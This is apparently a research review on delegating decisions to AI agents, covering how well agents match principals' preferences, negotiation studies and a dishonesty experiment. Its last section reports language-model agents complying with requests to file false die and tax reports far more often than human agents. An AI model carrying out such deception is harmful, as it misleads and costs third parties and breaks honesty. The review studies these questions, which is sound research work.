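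Many people would rather stay involved than leave everything to either kind of representative. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about tasks from nine areas of life. Participants were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional tasks. When those open to some automation described how an agent should do a task, they asked it to help or work alongside them in 66% of the answers and to carry out the task itself in 48% (some answers did both). Wheeler and colleagues call this a preference for "bounded autonomy". But participants explicitly kept a right to review, override or decide in only 9% of the answers. More people might have mentioned this if the survey had asked about it directly.

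Other people also have expectations of an agent. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate 11 ways of splitting 10 pounds in the dictator game. For some participants a person made the split, and for others a language model made it on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus if they gave the most common rating, so their ratings reflect what they thought others considered appropriate.

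Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it, but they rated 8 of the 11 splits less appropriate when a model made them. The largest gap, for giving away 4 pounds, was a modest 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, where the four possible ratings were about 0.67 apart. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans considered it no less appropriate for a model than for a person to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. People may thus accept an agent that turns down unfair offers for its principal, but judge it a little more harshly than a person for making one. An agent that exactly follows a selfish person's wishes preserves her preference, even if others disapprove.

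### A paired design for delegation

People's impressions of an agent can't replace a person-by-person comparison, since He and colleagues found that people project their own choices onto a model. A full version of the paired design has six steps:

1. Each participant makes a series of choices, such as 20 choices between two flights, and the agent never sees them.
2. The participant writes instructions for the agent.
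3. The agent makes the same 20 choices by following the instructions, several times in fresh sessions.
4. A few weeks later, the participant makes the 20 choices again.
5. The researchers check how often an agent with a stranger's instructions matches the participant's original choices.
6. They do the same with an agent that received no instructions.

Participants choose first so that neither the agent's choices nor their own instructions influence their choices. The drawback is that choosing may help them work out what they want, or lead them to write instructions that fit those 20 pairs too closely. Ellis and Huang instead had participants make 13 choices between lotteries, write instructions, and then make 13 new choices, which served as the test. They didn't tell participants that the new choices would be compared with the agent's, so participants had no reason to make them fit the instructions.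 Another solution is to have half of the participants write their instructions first and check whether the order matters.

The score should be the average share of matches across the agent's runs, because a real customer gets only one run. Scoring only the agent's most common choice would make the agent look better. If an agent has a 65% chance of matching on each pair of flights, the majority choice of five runs will match about 76% of the time.

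The second round of human choices shows how consistent the participants are, as in the twin studies. Comparing a participant's choices with those of an agent given a stranger's instructions shows how many matches come from wishes most people share, such as not paying too much. This needs no extra runs, because researchers can compare each agent's choices with those of all the other participants.

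An agent without instructions shows what the model chooses by default. Researchers need to compare a person's own agent with both this agent and a stranger's, because the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a person's own agent matches 65% of her choices, a stranger's agent 60% and an agent without instructions 65%. Her instructions work better for her than a stranger's would, but she would have done just as well without writing any.

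### From a stranger's agent to the person herself

Suppose participants agree with themselves 80% of the time on the retest, their own agents match 65% of their choices, and strangers' agents match 60%. Since strangers' agents do almost as well, a better score than the 65% is the share of the distance from stranger to self that the agent has covered:

(own agent − stranger's agent) / (self − stranger's agent) = (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25

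By the relative accuracy measure that Park and colleagues used, the person's own agent would score 81% and a stranger's agent would score 75%. The person's own agent is therefore only about a quarter of the way from the stranger's score to 100%.

Even a quarter may be too high, because an agent can sometimes match a person's choices more often than she matches her own. Suppose she has a favorite in every pair and picks it about 89% of the time. Her two sets of choices will agree about 80% of the time, but an agent that always picked her favorite would match about 89% of her choices. With 89% as the limit, the agent in the example has covered only about 17% of the distance. If she instead always makes the same choice in 60% of the pairs and chooses at random between the two options in the rest, she still agrees with herself 80% of the time, but no agent can be expected to match more than 80%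 of her choices.

An average of 65% can also hide large differences between people. Everyone's agent might match their choices slightly better than a stranger's would, or a quarter of the participants might have agents that match 80% of their choices while the others have agents that match 60%, no better than a stranger's. Twenty choices per person are too few to tell these cases apart reliably, since 65% is 13 matches and 60% is 12.

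The score also doesn't show how much each mismatch matters. For the woman going to the wedding, flight C is 20 dollars worse than B, and flight A is 130 dollars worse. Suppose she would book B on 20 similar trips. An agent that books C on 7 of them matches 65% of her choices and costs her the equivalent of 140 dollars, while one that books A on 4 of them matches 80% but costs her 520 dollars. Researchers could ask participants how much they would pay to replace the agent's choice with their own, and report the average loss alongside the match rate. Mismatches between equally good options would add nothing to that loss.

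If participants may have made mistakes, researchers can show them some of the cases where they and the AI system chose differently and ask which choice they would keep. Researchers should hide who made each choice, since people may favor an option simply because they or an AI system chose it before.

People may lose something by delegating even when the agent always chooses what they would have chosen. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, suggests that giving an agent full authority may weaken people's sense of autonomy and ownership, although this interpretation came after the results were in. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried more that automating a task would make life less fulfilling wanted the agent to do less of it.

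A good score for booking flights also doesn't show that the same agent should manage someone's savings. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it is rational to trust an agent with every possible decision only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with one's own. For a limited kind of decision, larger differences can be acceptable. Their analysis also covers an agent's reach, which is the set of options available to it. A study that gives people and agents the same list of flights doesn't test reach. An agent that matches every choice on the list might still miss good flights when it has to search for them, or find better ones that the person it acts for would never have seen.

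## Studies in which people's own agents chose for them

Ellis and Huang's study comes closest to the full paired design among those that gave people their own agents. It tests how much of a preference is lost when people tell an agent what they want, and whether they would do better to let the agent observe their choices.

### Describing a preference or showing it

In early 2026, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent while they could still see their choices. Each person had two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, one given the person's 13 choices and the other given the written instructions. The person and both agents then chose separately from 13 new pairs. A random draw decided whether the person's own choices or an agent's would determine a cash bonus, which gave participants a reason to write useful instructions.

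The table gives the average share of a person's new choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Basis for the prediction | Match with the person's new choices |
|---|---|
| Agent with no information about the person | 65% |
| Agent with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Agent with instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| Agent with the 13 choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

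An agent that knew nothing about the person matched between 8 and 9 of the 13 choices. Written instructions added less than one match, and the record of choices added slightly more than one. An agent that saw only two earlier choices did as well as one with written instructions if those choices came from the harder pairs or from the pairs that test for a preference for certainty. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, raised the match rate only to 68%.

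The same agent did better with Claude's instructions than with people's own, so it could evidently act on a good description, and people's descriptions must have left something out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. But having a model write the instructions does not always help. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions led to a match of 71%, no better than people's own.

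The agent with the choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, the agent with the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang found no significant gap between the agents among people whose first 13 choices never departed from expected utility theory, for example by favoring a guaranteed gain. Each departure, up to a maximum of four, was associated with a match rate about 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. Perhaps such preferences are harder to put into words. Someone whose caution depends on whether a gain is guaranteed has more to explain than someone who wants the highest average payment.

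Without a retest, it is hard to judge how good 74% is. If people would repeat 80% of their own choices, the agent with the choices closed 60% of the gap between an uninformed agent and the person (9 of 15 points). If they would repeat 95%, it closed only 30% (9 of 30 points). Ellis and Huang also did not report how well a stranger's instructions would have worked.

When an agent receives both a person's instructions and her earlier choices, the two may conflict. The two Claude agents disagreed on about a quarter of the choices. In these cases, a Claude agent given both kinds of information sided with the instructions 67% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. A person who switches from Claude to GPT-5.4 may therefore find that the same instructions carry less weight relative to her earlier choices.

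### Choosing an agent without knowing how it will choose

Ellis and Huang also asked participants which of their two agents should act for them. Of those whose agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly different from guessing. Participants don't seem to have chosen carelessly, since 82% of all participants picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other.

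With only 13 test choices, the better agent can look worse by chance. Chance should largely cancel out in group averages, but these also suggest that people misjudged the agents. People who picked the agent that had their instructions expected it to be more accurate, but on average the other agent was. Those who picked the agent that had their choices were right about which was better but greatly overestimated the difference.

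People also misjudge agents that have no information about them. In a study by He and colleagues, participants made decisions about risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if a prediction was close enough to the model's average choice. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so cautious people predicted more cautious choices than bold people did. Experience with such systems made no detectable difference.

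Participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o. Their predictions about other people were much more accurate, presumably because they expected both to choose as people generally do, and GPT-4o often doesn't.

He and colleagues use a theoretical model to show how this can lead people to delegate too much. Suppose that a woman would put 20 of her 100 dollars into a risky fund, while an agent would put in all 100. If she expects the agent to choose halfway between its real choice and hers, she predicts 60 dollars and expects a gap of 40, although the real gap is 80. She would accept a gap of up to 30 dollars to avoid the effort of deciding for herself, so she keeps the decision.

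Suppose that a better-aligned agent would put in only 60 dollars. She predicts that it will put in 40, which is 20 more than she would, and lets it decide. The real gap is 40 dollars, more than she was willing to accept, so the better agent has left her worse off. Someone with more unusual preferences might avoid this, because even if her prediction leaned towards her own choice, she would still expect a gap large enough to stop her from delegating.

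The experiment is about the decision to delegate, which comes before any instructions. GPT-4o received no information about the participants, so the results don't show how well it would have done if it had been told what they wanted.

### Pages, films, books and podcasts

People also let agents make choices that express their tastes, not just choices between lotteries. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, asked whether such choices become more alike when agents make them. They measured how unpopular the chosen items are with other people (distinctiveness) and how much the items chosen for one person differ from each other (diversity).

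In their first study, Matz and colleagues used profiles that 1,000 American Facebook users had shared with researchers through an app between 2007 and 2012. For each user, they drew 100 pages that the person followed, such as those of musicians or newspapers, and arranged them in 50 pairs. GPT-4o chose one page from each pair, both as a generic agent that received no information about the user and as a personalized agent. The personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages that the user followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates.

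Both options in every pair were pages that the person already followed, so the agent couldn't choose something the person had shown no interest in. Nobody knows which of the two the person would have preferred. For the human side of the comparison, Matz and colleagues picked one page from each pair at random. This baseline represents the mix of things a person liked, but it includes no choices by that person to compare with the agent's.

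The second study recorded real decisions by 348 people. They browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts in a web application that resembled a streaming service or an online shop, and chose between 10 and 15 of each. A generic agent and a personalized one, both running on GPT-5-mini, then chose the same number of items from the same lists. The personalized agent had a 20-line profile based on the person's past conversations with ChatGPT.

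The table compares the agents' choices with the random picks in the first study and with people's own choices in the second. The figures are standardized differences, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. A minus sign means the agents' choices were less distinctive or less diverse.

| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Diversity of topics | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
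| Facebook pages, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalized | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts, personalized | +0.74 | About 0 | −0.18 |

The last column is not comparable between the studies because for Facebook pages it reflects differences in the followers' personalities, while in the second study it reflects how much the item descriptions differed in meaning.

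The clearest result is that the generic agent strongly favored popular films, books and podcasts. If many people used such an agent, their choices would become much more alike. Personalization reversed this effect, but the choices the personalized agent made for each person were somewhat more similar to one another in content than the person's own choices were.

Whether an agent seems to make people more conventional can depend on the baseline. In the second study, people's own selections were 0.63 standard deviations less distinctive than a random selection from the lists, because people tend to like popular things. The personalized agent's selections were only 0.15 standard deviations less distinctive than random, so the agent chose less popular items than people chose for themselves, although it would seem to favor popular items if compared only with random picks. The first study compared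 agents' selections only with random picks. Those picks came from pages each person already liked, so they were a more personal baseline than a random draw from a catalog, but the small loss of distinctiveness for personalized agents in that study is still weak evidence about the effect of delegation.

Even in the second study, Matz and colleagues do not report in their main results how many of an agent's picks were also the person's own, which is the number that would matter most to someone who delegates. Someone who chose 12 little-known comedies could receive 12 little-known documentaries that were just as distinctive and as diverse in topic, and not want to watch any of them. If a person and an agent each picked 12 of the 150 films at random, they would share about one film on average (12 × 12 / 150 = 0.96). A useful report would compare the actual overlap with this figure and with the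 overlap between the person's picks and those of other people's agents.

Matz and colleagues checked whether people with unusual or varied tastes also had agents that made unusual or varied choices. They found little sign of this for most personalized agents. The exception was an agent that received the person's own selections in the same category, especially when it picked all its items at once. But the researchers removed those selections from the agent's list, so it was in effect choosing what the person should watch or read next. The study didn't record what the person would have picked next.

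The same agent narrowed people's choices sharply when it picked one item at a time. The researchers added each pick to the record the agent used for the next one, so an early preference for one category could reinforce itself. Topic diversity was 1.72 standard deviations below that of a random selection, compared with 0.39 below when the agent picked everything at once and 0.36 below when people chose for themselves. An agent that buys someone one book a month and treats each purchase as evidence of that person's taste would have the same problem, even though the person chose none of the later books.

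### Bargaining with someone else's agent

So far, each agent has had a fixed list of options, but in a negotiation, what an agent can get also depends on the other side. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write two sets of instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota Camry, one for buying and one for selling. The seller could get 18,000 dollars elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for 22,000, so there were 4,000 dollars to divide. Without an agreement, neither side gained anything. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and their bonus depended on how much of the 4,000 dollars their agents won.

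In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), where agents negotiated on people's instructions, results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The results depended heavily on who had written the instructions. If agents made everyone negotiate alike, only random sampling should have caused variation. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of the instructions, converted into numbers, explained 63%. The writers' gender and personality predicted the results even though the agents had no access to this information, and sometimes the pattern was the reverse of the one found when people negotiated for themselves.

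Imas and colleagues paid all the participants for the same thing so that differences in taste would not affect the results. If everyone wants as much money as possible, then a seller whose agent gets 19,000 dollars had the same preference as one whose agent gets 21,000, but got a worse result. The variation is then mostly due to differences in people's skill at writing instructions, which Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency". An agent's results can therefore depend on who wrote its instructions without showing that the writer's preferences carried over to the agent's choices.

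The payment scheme may not have removed every difference in taste. Someone who dislikes hard bargaining might write gentler instructions even if it costs her part of a small bonus, and her agent's modest result would reflect a real preference. Researchers can't distinguish such a preference from poor instructions with this design. They could if they gave participants different goals, such as a high price or a quick sale, and checked whether the results follow the goals. They could also show each participant the negotiation afterwards and ask whether she would have wanted a tougher agent.

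*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes another competition, organized by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents, which then held 182,812 negotiations with each other. The strategy in the prompt was again a main influence on the results.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that instructions had much less effect in a market for real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded without consulting anyone, and made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in the market whose deals people carried out. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices people had named.

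The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The participants in the car market wrote a whole strategy, while the employees gave prices and brief wishes about style. The clear effects of the employees' instructions came through the asking price, which is also the easiest part to state exactly.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which the deals were only simulated. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The employees hardly noticed the difference and rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two versions and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's purchases and sales higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a difference that could easily be due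 to chance.

These rankings come closer to the endorsement standard than anything in the car market, because people judged what their agents had bought and sold. But Anthropic was testing its own models on its own staff, and it didn't record what people would have traded for themselves. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase evidently fit his taste, but a person who knew he had the first snowboard would probably have bought something else.

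### Preferences that change during the process

All these studies assume that people's preferences are fixed before the agent becomes involved. That assumption is weakest when the subject is new to people. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied agents that could one day manage household energy use, which few people have settled views about. Twelve people in the United Kingdom completed a survey about their values, personality and home. GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description, which the person corrected and added to in an interview. The participants then answered questions about energy, read their agents' answers to the same questions and refined the descriptions where the answers differed.

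Later, the participants and their agents answered new questions separately. Participants sometimes took neither side, but the agents always took one, and they expressed strong views more often. The agents also agreed with each other more than the people did. On questions with numerical answers, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. On a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available, the agent was in favor and the person against in every clear disagreement. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, and the agents, which had no information about cars, stressed the benefits for the power grid.

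The agents matched their principals best on questions where most people agreed. A match on such a question is poor evidence that the description helped, as with the digital twins that did no better than the item mean. Adding detail also had a drawback. After one participant explained their opposition to a special energy tariff for poorer households, the agent opposed a related proposal in the final survey, but the participant was neutral about it.

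Even so, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. They hadn't seen the agents' answers to the final survey, and they had been able to correct the poor answers they saw during the interviews. Fell suggests further reasons, including that people tend to accept flattering general descriptions as personal and to feel attached to things they helped make.

Some participants also moved towards their agent's answer. One had opposed automatic control of household appliances, but after reading the agent's answer decided that they objected only to control by an outside company and would accept automatic controls at home. Another had wanted the special tariff to encourage people to use less power at busy times, but realised after reading the agent's answer that this might be hard for the households concerned.

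The agent did well when compared with what these people thought after reading its text, but badly when compared with what they had said before. The change in their views might be an improvement, since people often understand their own views better after hearing them put another way. It might also be persuasion by fluent text presented as their own opinion. To tell which, researchers could show some participants an answer from a stranger's agent, labeled as their own agent's, and see whether they move towards it just as readily. They could also ask participants again weeks later, when the text is no longer in front of them.

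With 12 participants, the study can't show how common any of this is, and Fell doesn't claim it can. The agents also only gave opinions and never controlled a heating system. But a single participant who adopts the agent's answer is enough to show that a person who agrees with an agent after talking to it may no longer hold their earlier preference.

### Asking an agent to do what one would not do oneself

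The paired design starts from what people choose for themselves, but experiments on cheating raise a doubt about that starting point. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a task in which people roll a die in private and earn as many cents as the number they report, from 1 to 6. After ten rolls, researchers can tell from the reports whether a group has cheated.

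The researchers assigned 597 participants at random to one of four conditions. Some reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Share who were honest or asked for honesty |
|---|---|
| The person | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Machine, trained on examples that the person selected | About 50% |
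| Machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were very similar in a second experiment with 801 people, who could decide whether to use the machine. About half did.

Participants were randomly assigned either to use the dial or to report in person. No one did both, but the totals still set a minimum for how many people would act differently in the two conditions. If 95% of such people report honestly themselves and only 15% ask the machine for honesty, then at least 80%, give or take about 7 percentage points, would report honestly themselves but not ask the machine to.

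The form of the instructions mattered more than whether a machine was involved. Someone who writes a rule has to state that a roll of 2 should become a 6, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the cheating to the machine. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating morally easier, because people can get the money without telling the machine to lie. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. When the task was to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people intended a machine to declare slightly less of the income than a human agent, 82.9% on average compared with 85.0%.

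These results make it hard to say what preserving a preference would require. A woman might truthfully report a 2 herself but set her agent's dial to maximum profit. An agent that reports the 2 does what she would have done, and one that reports a 6 does what she seems to have asked for. If she is honest because she wants the report to be true, the first agent serves her better, and she didn't see what she was asking for when she set the dial. If she only dislikes telling the lie herself, she may prefer the second. We can't tell which motive she has from her own conduct, which is the same in both cases, or from the dial setting, which is too vague.

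Researchers could show a participant exactly what her agent reported, as the endorsement standard requires, and then ask whether she endorses it. She may be reluctant to approve of a lie openly, even if she was glad of the money, so they would also need to record whether she keeps the money or corrects the report in private.

The language model agents also added to the problem by complying with requests to cheat more often than human agents did. When people asked for full cheating in the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of such requests across the die and tax tasks, although refusing cost them money. Newer models may respond differently. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was adding a sentence to the person's instructions that explicitly prohibited false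 reports.

An agent that obeys this sentence departs from its principal's instructions but behaves as nearly everyone did when reporting for themselves. Whether it should do so depends partly on the people the lie would harm, so comparing a principal with her agent cannot settle the question. After trying the alternatives, 74% of participants in both the die task and the tax task said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.
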